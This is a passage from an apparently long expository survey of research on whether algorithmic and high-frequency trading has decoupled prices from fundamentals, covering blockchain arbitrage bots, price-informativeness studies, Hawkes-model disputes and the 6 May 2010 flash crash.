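Traders also send speculative messages on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read, and many of the failed messages stay in the ledger permanently. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, some of which act as exchanges by holding pools of two tokens and quoting a price between them. If a token costs $100 in one pool and $103 in another, an automated trader, or bot, can buy in the first and sell in the second within a single transaction. The first bot to do this takes the $3 and brings the two prices together. It finishes with more of whatever it started with, so its owner doesn't need to know what either token is worth. As in London, the record shows prices converging but doesn't establish that any of them is right.

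Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. When bots compete for a $3 profit, the order of transactions within the block decides who gets it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) describes how bots bid for position in the network's early years. Transactions waited in a public pool, and the miners who assembled the blocks generally put the highest-paying ones first. A bot that saw a rival offer a fee of $1 could resend its own transaction with $1.20, the rival could respond with $1.50, and so on until a miner completed the next block. The losing transaction often went into the block too, failed because the opportunity had gone, and still cost its sender a fee. Much of the profit therefore went to miners, whereas stock traders spend theirs on cables and chips.

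Most of this bidding has since moved out of public view. According to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026), bots now compete in auctions held by the specialists who build Ethereum's blocks, and generally only the winner's transaction reaches the ledger. Ethereum's public record therefore now omits most of the losers, as a stock exchange's public feed does.

Races between bots are still visible on cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Optimism and Base. These networks produce a block every two seconds and don't show pending transactions to the public. A bot has little time to find an opportunity and act on it, so many bots send transactions that search for one while they run and stop if they find nothing. Fees can also decide the order of transactions here, but *When Priority Fails* (2025) reports that bots seldom offer higher fees and prefer to send duplicates of the same transaction.

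Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, searched all three networks for transactions that did nothing except pay a fee, and found nearly 1.4 billion made between September 2023 and July 2025. They also identified the bots that trade on price gaps or borrowers' forced sales, and compared their successful attempts with their wasted ones.

| Measure | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
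|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions with no effect, as a share of all transactions | 2.6% | 24% | 37% |
| Bots' attempts that succeeded | 72% | under 5% | 2% |
| Bots in profit, ignoring the cost of wasted attempts | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| Bots in profit, including that cost | 72% | 24% | 28% |

Races account for only some wasted transactions. The bots send 73% of the wasted transactions on Optimism and about 60% on Base, but only 3% on Ethereum, where ordinary trades that failed and phishing attempts make up much of the rest. Counting only transactions that the network marks as failed would understate the total. On Optimism, 81% of the transactions with no effect ran to completion, usually because the program had checked the prices, found nothing worth doing and stopped. On Base the figure was 67%.

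Five bots made 45% of the wasted arbitrage attempts on Optimism but only 14% of the successful trades. Pahari and colleagues found that bots relying purely on speculative arbitrage lost money as a group on both Optimism and Base, after fees for failed attempts. On Base, the 6% of bots that use both advance calculation and searching on the network made 79% of the profit. One owner can run several bots, so profits may be more concentrated among owners than among bots.

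In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) followed price-gap trading on Base from June 2025 to February 2026. Bots that searched for price gaps while their transactions were running carried out 23% of this trading but produced 95% of the wasted attempts, which used much of the network's capacity. Base then began to order transactions in small slices within each block, and later raised its minimum fee. Transactions that scan many pools are large, so they were more likely to miss the earliest slice, and the higher fee made every failure more expensive. Many of the heaviest searchers dropped out. New token launches in September temporarily brought some searching back, but by the end of the period wasted attempts used a smaller share of the network's capacity and more of its fee income came from successful trades. Budish and colleagues blame stock exchanges' rules for the races there, and on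 Base, at least, changing the rules altered how bots competed.

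## Price records: do prices still follow news and earnings?

Researchers test whether prices have decoupled from fundamentals by comparing a price with something they can observe, such as the price a few seconds later, the company's earnings in later years, or the news at the moment the price moved. They can't use profits from speed for this test because those profits don't measure whether prices are right.

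### Faster quotes and smaller errors

Algorithms trade more in shares that are already easy to trade, so simply comparing shares with a lot of algorithmic trading and shares with little would mislead. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) avoided this problem by using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's specialists, who each managed trading in particular shares, used to publish the best buying and selling prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began to replace this manual work with software that issued a new quote whenever the order book changed. It switched shares over in stages, so those that had switched could be compared with those still waiting. Algorithms benefit from fresh quotes, and message traffic rose in the shares that had switched.

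For large companies, spreads narrowed after the switch and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. According to the published abstract, quotes also became more informative and trades played a smaller part in moving prices. When bad news arrives, a fast market maker lowers its quote before anybody can sell at the old price. The share reaches the same price as it would with a slow market maker, but the fast one avoids a loss.

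Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, looked at high-frequency traders specifically. Nasdaq gave them every trade in 120 shares during 2008 and 2009, with labels showing whether one of 26 high-frequency firms had taken an existing offer or had posted the offer that someone else took. They split each share's price, $p_t$, into two parts:

$$p_t = m_t + s_t, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + w_t$$

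The permanent part, $m_t$, changes by an unpredictable amount $w_t$ that does not tend to reverse. The temporary part, $s_t$, is a pricing error that fades. After the pension fund's sale, the ten-cent fall belongs to $s_t$ if the price recovers and to $m_t$ if it stays down.

When high-frequency firms took other traders' offers, they tended to buy before permanent price rises and when the temporary error had made a share too cheap. Both kinds of trade bring the price closer to its permanent part, and the pattern held even on the most volatile days. Trades on offers the firms had posted themselves went the opposite way because better-informed traders often accepted those offers, but income from the spread and exchange rebates more than covered the losses. The firms' trades were also correlated with public information, including economic announcements and imbalances in the order book.

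This is good evidence that fast traders remove small errors, but only very short-lived ones, since the firms' trades predicted price changes less than three or four seconds ahead. "Permanent" also means only that the statistical model predicts no reversal, so if a share is 10% too expensive for several years, the error is included in $m_t$ and counted as information. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that the data also cannot show how other people would have traded without the fast firms.

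The same result could also arise because high-frequency firms trade ahead of slower buyers. Brogaard and colleagues cite a study by Hirschey, using similar Nasdaq data, in which high-frequency firms' buying in one second predicted other traders' buying soon afterwards. A program that buys before a slower buyer pushes the price in the direction it was about to go anyway. This would count as a contribution to accuracy in the test, even if the slower buyer was an analyst who had done all the research. This is the conflict that Stiglitz described, and finding out whether it matters requires studying prices over longer periods than a few seconds.

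### Less information before earnings reports

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) examined stock prices in the weeks before companies publish their earnings. If investors have researched a company, most of the price change happens before the report appears; otherwise, the price jumps on the day. Using data from the SEC, the US securities regulator, on 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares over one quarter), Weller found that prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation of additional algorithmic trading. The shortfall appeared up to a month before the report.

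Prices can become more accurate from second to second and less accurate from month to month. Suppose a share trades at $10 and the company's next report will show it is worth $11. In a market with few algorithms, analysts' buying raises the price to $10.70 during the month before the report, and the last 30 cents follow in the ten minutes after it. With more algorithms, research pays less, so the price reaches only $10.63 before the report, but the last 37 cents follow within a second. Someone who studied only the ten minutes after the report would conclude that the market had improved. But throughout the month before, the price was further from $11 than it would have been with few algorithms, and anyone who sold just before the report received seven cents less per share.

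The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Weller describes them as a tension between acquiring information and incorporating it into prices. Theorists have found several ways better technology could produce this tension. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2017) models traders who can either study companies or extract what others know from their orders. It shows that general progress in data processing can shift effort from one activity to the other. In *Speed Acquisition*, cheaper information can encourage investors to pay for speed as well. Different investors' information then enters the price at different times, and the price can end up less accurate in the long run.

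Weller concludes that algorithmic trading "may" make prices less informative. A loss of around a tenth hurts people who trade before earnings reports, but prices still reflect most of the information about earnings.

### Predicting earnings years ahead

Companies decide whether to build factories based on what they expect to earn over years, so a share price that anticipates earnings by only a month is of limited use to them. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) tests how well share prices predict earnings further ahead. It measures the variation in companies' future earnings that current prices can predict. If companies with share prices one standard deviation above average went on to earn three cents more per dollar of assets, the measure would be three cents, and it would be zero if prices were unrelated to future earnings.

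By this measure, prices have become better since 1960 at predicting earnings three to five years ahead. The improvement came mainly from fast-growing companies, companies with traded options, and companies whose shares institutions own and trade heavily. This is evidence against a general weakening of the link between prices and fundamentals. However, in an earlier version of the study, Bai and colleagues used stock and bond prices to forecast earnings and found no improvement since 1960, so the answer appears to depend on how the link is measured.

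The measured rise in price informativeness also depends on which companies are in the sample. Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, argued that most of the rise came from a change in the make-up of the S&P 500, whose members had become older and larger. Suppose the share prices of large companies always score 5 for informativeness and those of smaller companies always score 2. If large companies go from half of the sample to four-fifths, the average rises from 3.5 to 4.4, although no company's share price has become more informative.

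The final version of *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) found that prices of large growth companies had come to reflect more about future earnings. For small companies, and for "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their assets or earnings, the information in prices stayed flat or declined. Farboodi and colleagues argue that data about a large company is worth more because investors can put more money behind what they learn, so data processing concentrated on the biggest companies as they grew.

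Neither group of researchers isolated the effect of trading algorithms. Their records begin in 1960, decades before fast trading, and much else has changed since, including who owns shares and what companies must disclose. But the complaint that prices have lost touch with fundamentals does not fit the largest growth companies, whose prices became more closely connected to later earnings during the years when machines took over most share trading. The complaint has better support among smaller companies, where a decline in research would also do more damage because fewer analysts follow them.

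### Large moves without news

A price may predict earnings quite well over five years and still jump for no good reason in between. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1989) compared daily price movements with the news. According to *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016), it is one of several studies in which news could explain only a small fraction of the jumps.

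Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, repeated the exercise within the trading day. They matched 93,698 news items about individual companies, an average of one per company every five days, to high-frequency records of share prices. Neither company news nor market-wide news could explain how often or how far prices jumped. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, one of the researchers, used a fairly strict definition of a jump in *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), counting only price moves at least four times the normal size. Each share still jumped seven or eight times a day, while news about it arrived once every three days. With about 22 jumps for every news item, news would account for fewer than one jump in twenty even if every item had caused one.

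Joulin and colleagues also ruled out very large trades as the main cause of the jumps. They suspect that most jumps happen when the order book is nearly empty, so even an ordinary order moves the price a long way. Prices stayed unusually volatile after a jump, but on average became less volatile after news.

News accounts for a larger share of price jumps as the jumps get bigger. Each doubling in size makes jumps without news about 16 times rarer, but jumps with news only about 6.5 times rarer. Bouchaud calculated that if both patterns continued, news would become the more common cause at 60 times the normal jump size, far beyond anything in the data.

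Other economists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tended to come soon after new information. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a jump. A test that flags seven jumps a day will include many that newspapers wouldn't explain, while a stricter test will pick out the days of earnings reports and interest rate decisions.

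The share of jumps linked to news also depends on which news is counted. *Riding Wavelets* (2024) counted a jump as news-related if it came within three minutes of an item about the company or a major American announcement, and only about 4.3% of jumps qualified. But its list would have missed a decision by the oil producers' group OPEC, which moves the shares of companies it doesn't name, and the opening of the impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump in September 2019.

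Classifying jumps by their shape is one way to avoid relying on incomplete lists of news. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) found that a jump caused by news usually comes out of a calm market, because nobody was expecting it, and the disturbance then dies away. Without news, volatility tends to build up faster and faster before the jump and takes longer to settle afterwards. *Riding Wavelets* sorts jumps by similar features without using news, and applies the method to moments when many shares jump together. The shape is only indirect evidence of a cause. If news leaks out gradually before an announcement, the jump may look as though it happened without news, and one careless order in a calm market may cause a jump that looks like a response to news.

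### Measuring chain reactions

Even without a list of news, it is possible to estimate how many price changes are reactions to earlier price changes. The usual tool is the Hawkes model, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the model, the rate at which events happen at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i), \qquad n=\int_0^\infty \phi(u)\,du$$

The background rate, $\mu$, is the rate of events that arrive from outside. Each past event, at time $t_i$, adds to the current rate, and the function $\phi$ describes how this influence fades. The total influence of one event over all later times is the branching ratio, $n$, which is the average number of further events it directly triggers.

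If three price changes a minute come from outside the market and $n$ is 0.7, those three trigger 2.1 more on average, which trigger 1.47 more, and so on. The total is $3/(1-0.7)$, or 10 price changes a minute, of which 7 are reactions to other price changes. The branching ratio is therefore also the share of price changes that the market generates itself. With the same three outside changes, the total would be 30 a minute if $n$ were 0.9 and 300 if it were 0.99. A market with $n$ equal to 1 is "critical", meaning on the edge of a chain reaction that never ends.

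A high branching ratio would not by itself prove that prices are wrong. The model doesn't use news data, and it classifies a price change as external only if earlier price changes don't help to predict it. If a company reports good earnings and the price climbs to its new level in ten steps, the model may classify one step as external and nine as reactions, although all ten reflect the same earnings report. An investor who splits a well-researched purchase into small orders can produce the same pattern.

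### The dispute over the branching ratio

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, were the first to estimate the branching ratio $n$ for a financial market. They used more than 24 million changes in the midpoint price of the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500. The ratio rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to 0.6 by 2002 and 0.7 to 0.8 after 2007, while the background rate showed no comparable rise. They linked the increase to algorithmic trading because high-frequency firms went from placing under 10% of American stock orders to an estimated 60% over roughly the same period. This is still the most direct statistical case that algorithmic trading has made price changes depend more on earlier price changes.

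A year later, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same future and found no increase at all.

| | Filimonov and Sornette | Hardiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1998–2010 | 1998–2011 |
| Data fitted at a time | 10 to 30 minutes | two months |
| How an event's influence fades | exponentially, on one time scale | as a power law, from milliseconds to weeks |
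| $n$ in the late 1990s | about 0.3 | about 1 |
| $n$ after 2007 | 0.7 to 0.8 | about 1 |

Hardiman and colleagues argued that the rise came from the short windows. If traders react to an event over several hours, a 30-minute window misses most of the reactions, so they get counted as outside events. As traders react faster, more of their reactions fall inside the window and $n$ appears to grow. Hardiman and colleagues checked this by generating artificial data in which $n$ was always exactly 1 and only the speed of reaction increased. When they analyzed these data with Filimonov and Sornette's method, they got a rising curve much like the original.

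Bouchaud and Hardiman then confirmed their result with a simpler method in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014). It requires only the number of events in each of many long windows:

$$n\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

When events are independent, the variance of the count per window equals its mean, and $n$ is zero. Chain reactions make some windows much busier than others, which raises the variance. With a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500, for example, $n$ is 0.8. The estimate of $n$ for the E-mini was again close to 1, and it showed no trend once the windows were shortened to match the increasing speed of computers. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, also concludes that the first estimate was biased.

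But longer windows can make the branching ratio look too high. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that markets have busy and quiet periods for reasons unrelated to chain reactions. When they combined artificial data from periods with different rates, the fitted branching ratio was close to 1, although no event triggered any other and the ratio should have been 0.

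An example with the simple formula shows why. Suppose a market averages 60 price changes an hour on quiet days and 540 on busy days, with equal numbers of each, and every price change is independent. The mean is 300 an hour. The variance is 57,900, of which 300 comes from chance and $240^2$ from the difference between the two kinds of day. The formula gives $n=0.93$, even though this market has no chain reactions.

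Later work has mostly weakened the case for a branching ratio $n$ of 1. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, allowed for changes in outside activity and found that $n$ for the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate was usually far from 1, whatever the window length. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) shows that when a record contains a brief runaway episode with $n = 1.35$, fitting the whole record as a steady process gives an estimate just under 1. Maciejewski treats an estimate of exactly 1 as a sign of a problem with the data or the model.

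The data feed can also make a single price change look like a chain reaction. In the United States, a central processor combines the quotes from all the stock exchanges into a national best price. Suppose the best buying offer for a share is $20.00, the best selling offer is $20.01, and both are about to rise by a cent. One exchange reports a new buying offer at $20.01 before another reports that its selling offer at $20.01 has gone. For about half a millisecond, the feed shows $20.01 as both the buying and the selling price. The midpoint therefore rises in two half-cent steps instead of one one-cent step, and a Hawkes model counts the second step as a reaction to the first.

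In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Lee (2026) found that about half of the recorded quote changes in eight heavily traded shares were these or similar brief states. The raw branching ratio is then roughly one half plus half the true value, so a true value of 0.4 would appear as 0.7. Removing the brief states left only about a third of the apparent triggering within one second. Combining quotes from several exchanges can't have caused the dispute over the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange, but it does weaken similar claims about shares.

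More data may not settle the matter. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proved that slow reactions and outside events look almost the same in any record of limited length. In ordinary statistical problems, halving the error takes four times as much data. If influence fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues measured over days and weeks, the theorem implies that it takes about 19 times as much in the worst case. They would then need more than 260 years of records instead of 14, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

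Hardiman and colleagues agree with the other side that reactions within half an hour have become a larger part of the total, and they too attribute this to faster trading. It remains unproven whether algorithms have increased the total amount of chain reaction or only compressed the same amount into less time.

### Two centuries of excess movement

Robert Shiller showed in 1981, long before anyone fitted a Hawkes model to prices, that share prices fluctuate more than later changes in dividends can justify. Others have argued ever since about how to explain the excess.

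Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2026), in *Revisiting the excess volatility puzzle through the lens of the Chiarella model*, took the question back to about 1800, using monthly prices of share indices, bonds, commodities and currencies. Their model contains investors who buy when an asset is cheap relative to its value, trend followers who buy because its price has been rising, and people who trade for other reasons. Leaving aside random trading and changes in value, the price settles at fundamental value only if

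$$\kappa>\alpha(\beta\gamma-1)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the value investors' pull on the price, $\beta$ is the weight of the trend followers, $\gamma$ is how sharply they respond to a trend, and $\alpha$ is how quickly they forget old prices. If trend followers are too strong, the price keeps swinging above and below the value. Fitted to the historical data, the model implies that share indices have been about four times as volatile as their underlying value. In many of the markets, the price was more likely to be clearly too high or clearly too low than about right.

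Kurth and colleagues infer fundamental value from prices alone, without using dividends or earnings. This weakens their estimate, because a mistake in the model's assumptions about value would carry over into the factor of four. The figure is similar to earlier estimates, though. In *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, Wehrli and Sornette (2022) used a different method, applying a relative of the Hawkes model to price changes within the day. They found that feedback amplifies outside shocks about five times in share futures and about twice in exchange rates.

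People did all the trading for most of the two centuries that Kurth and colleagues cover, and Cutler, Poterba and Summers also found large moves without news before high-frequency trading existed. Unexplained price movement is real, but it is evidence against computers only if it has increased, and the attempt to show an increase ran into the problem of short windows. The clearest change in the records is in timing. Hardiman and colleagues found that the shortest delay between one price change and the next one it triggers fell exponentially between 1998 and 2011, at roughly the rate that computer chips got faster. Value traders who once had an afternoon to step in during a chain reaction may now have only minutes.

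## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged for no obvious reason and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 1,010 points for the day, or about 9%. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US futures and securities regulators, published that September.

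### A nervous market and a large order

Share prices were already falling that morning. Greece was struggling to pay its debts, and the crisis had turned violent in Athens the day before. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, traders had become much less willing to commit to buying. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index, had shrunk from almost $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion.

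At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect shares it already owned against a further fall. It set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. Farmer and Skouras worried about this kind of program.

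In the previous year, the company had sold as many contracts in a single day once. That time, its staff entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

### How passing contracts around sped up the selling

High-frequency firms and arbitrageurs bought many of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs bought the E-mini because it had become cheap and sold shares or the index fund SPY, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. But the high-frequency firms soon began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts and reduced their holdings by about 2,000. In 14 seconds just before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their holdings rose by only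 about 200. The regulators called this rapid buying and selling a "hot-potato" effect.

Trading among fast firms was dangerous because the fund company's program sold more when trading volume rose. Suppose the program sells one contract to a fast firm, which sells it to a second fast firm, and so on until the fifth buyer keeps it. The investor has sold one contract, but trading volume has risen by five. The program therefore sells more in the next minute, although no additional long-term buyer has appeared. Fast firms pass the new contracts around too, and volume rises again.

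The loop has a branching ratio, like the chains of price changes in a Hawkes model. If each contract changes hands $m$ times before somebody keeps it, counting the program's own sale, then each sale leads to $0.09m$ more. With 10,000 contracts a minute of unrelated trading, total volume settles at

$$V=\frac{10{,}000}{1-0.09m}$$

The program sells about 990 contracts a minute if $m$ is 1, about 1,640 if $m$ is 5, and 9,000 if $m$ is 10. If $m$ exceeds 11, volume keeps growing until the order is finished. Nobody has published a measurement of $m$ for that afternoon, so these figures show only how sensitive the program was to traders who passed contracts on.

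Volume did rise quickly. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which the owner of the futures exchange published four days later, gives totals for each five minutes:

| New York time | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 6,649 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 22,289 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 24,848 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 205,188 | 18,467 |

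By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. This is a little less than the table implies, which is expected because the program followed the previous minute's volume and volume was rising. The table can't show how much of the rise the program caused. Frightened investors also trade more, so some of this volume would have appeared without the program.

### The five-second pause

The E-mini lost more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27. By then, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

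An order book this thin is especially vulnerable to stop orders, which are instructions to sell as soon as the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The Chicago exchange's software checked for this and stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds if waiting stop orders were about to move its price beyond a range of six index points, or roughly 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

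The pause began at 2:45:28, with the E-mini at 1,056, its low for the day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the plunge. CME Group credits the pause with drawing buyers back, and the timing supports this. But CME Group owns the exchange, so it isn't a neutral judge, and we can't know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

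The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery. Waddell & Reed defended itself in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, saying that the E-mini had rallied during its trade and that the market normally absorbs orders of that size easily. The rally shows that the program's heavy selling wasn't enough to push the price down when buyers were present. But the company started selling when there were few buyers, and its first 35,000 contracts used up much of the remaining demand.

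### Trades at a penny and at $100,000

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Sudden price moves had triggered automatic pauses in many market makers' own software, and their staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some resumed trading with much wider spreads or smaller quotes, and others stayed out. Meanwhile, the falling prices set off small investors' stop orders, which arrived at nearly empty order books.

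Some order books had only stub quotes left. These were offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000, which let market makers who didn't want to trade meet the requirement to quote a price at all times. Market orders now reached these quotes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had been trading at around $40 but sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the recovery in Chicago had begun. Buyers of a few other shares paid as much as $100,000.

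CME Group blamed the stock exchanges' inconsistent rules. When the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a falling share, orders could go to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and had not slowed trading. This explanation fits Accenture, in which the NYSE slowed trading at 2:46:10, and Procter & Gamble, in which it slowed trading at 2:45:52, over a minute before the share reached its low of $39.37, but not 3M, which reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it.

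Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The stock exchanges later canceled these trades, but the futures exchange canceled none of its own. Under the 60% cutoff, a seller who had received $15 for a $40 share got the share back, though one who had received $18 did not. About 98% of the shares that traded in those 20 minutes did so within 10% of their 2:40 price.

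### What high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the three days before it, using confidential CFTC records that identify the accounts on both sides of every trade. An early version of their work informed the regulators' report, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. None was officially labeled as a "market maker" or any other type of trader, so Kirilenko and colleagues classified them by their behavior. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, finished each day with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the other 200 or so "Market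 Makers". Accounts whose net buying or selling over a day was at least 15% of their volume were "Fundamental" buyers or sellers. These labels describe only trading patterns, so a "Fundamental" trader had not necessarily studied any company.

As the price fell, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. During the four days, High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Even if both groups had bought up to those amounts and kept every contract, they would have absorbed less than a fifth of the difference. Accounts outside these groups bought most of it. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

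The researchers measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. The relationship for High Frequency Traders was much the same during the fall as on the previous three days. They bought just before the price rose and sold just before it dropped, as snipers do. On the three earlier days they made 34% of all purchases that took existing offers, but 58% of such purchases in the last 100 contracts before the best selling price rose. The relationship for Market Makers changed significantly on 6 May.

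High-frequency firms didn't start the selling, but they didn't change their behavior to absorb it either. When they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, the price dropped substantially further, which is hard to reconcile with CME Group's suggestion that they had helped support the market. They had no duty to support it, because the E-mini has no official market makers.

The finding that their behavior didn't change has limits. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so a statistical test could miss a modest change. The records also contain only completed trades. A firm that canceled all its offers to buy but kept trading in its usual pattern might look no different, even though the market was short of such offers.

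### Did one-sided trading drive market makers away?

Economists call order flow "toxic" when it comes from traders who know more than the market maker. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that order flow had been unusually toxic for hours before the crash and that market makers eventually left the market to limit their losses.

They measured toxicity with VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume $V$, so that a busy market fills them faster, and averages the imbalance between buying and selling over the last $n$ buckets:

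$$\text{VPIN}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|V_i^{sell}-V_i^{buy}\right|}{nV}$$

If sellers initiated the trades for 700 of a bucket's 1,000 contracts and buyers initiated the trades for the other 300, the imbalance is 0.4. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) used price changes to estimate this split for whole batches of trades, and reported that VPIN was a useful indicator of future volatility.

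Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it. They also concluded that it predicted volatility poorly and that most of its apparent success came from a mechanical link with the amount of trading. In a heated rejoinder, also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) said that their critics had attacked a method that they themselves didn't recommend, and that independent research supported the measure.

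How well VPIN indicates informed selling depends on how the split between buying and selling is estimated. If trades are classified as sales because the price is falling, VPIN will rise in almost any steep fall, whether or not the sellers knew anything. A high reading during the crash is then weak evidence of informed selling, and VPIN's value as a warning depends on readings from before the plunge, which are disputed. The broader idea that market makers retreat from one-sided selling doesn't depend on VPIN. The collapse in offers to buy fits that idea well, although market makers may have been reacting only to the size of the price moves.

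### Did arbitrage stop working?

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen present "suggestive evidence" that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down just before the crash. A seller in Chicago could then reach only the buyers there, and had to accept a much lower price to find enough of them.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. At the worst moment, a trader could in principle have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than the selling price of SPY. Most of the fund company's selling came after the break, which the researchers estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

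According to Menkveld and Yueshen, half of the fund company's sell orders were limit orders, which name a price, and the other half were market orders. This contradicts the claim by Nanex, a market data company, that the fund company only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less direct pressure on the price.

The regulators' account seems to conflict with this, because in it arbitrage worked well enough to spread the fall from futures to shares. Both could be true at different moments if arbitrageurs passed on the early selling and then stopped as trading became riskier. It is harder to tell whether the break caused the crash. Arbitrageurs have to complete two trades, and when prices are jumping they may lose money on the second, or an exchange may later cancel it. Fear of a crash could therefore have stopped arbitrage, so even if the break came before the crash, it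 may have been only an early symptom of the same stress.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015 the US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. They said he had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Sarao's software kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best selling price and moved them whenever the market moved, so they almost never traded. On 6 May 2010 these orders came to as much as $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the visible offers to sell. Programs that forecast prices by comparing buy and sell orders in the order book would have greatly overestimated the selling interest.

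The regulators' 2010 report didn't examine spoofing, and the trade records omit unfilled orders, so neither could properly test the theory that Sarao's fake orders caused the crash. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* covers a later millisecond-by-millisecond reconstruction of the complete order book. The researchers judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, a huge sale carried out carelessly in a fragile market. The timing also counts against the theory, because Sarao switched his software off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used similar methods on many other days when nothing dramatic happened. The fake orders may have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon, but there is little evidence that the crash depended on them.

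Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and no court tested the claim that he had helped cause the crash.

### The crash and the three senses of decoupling

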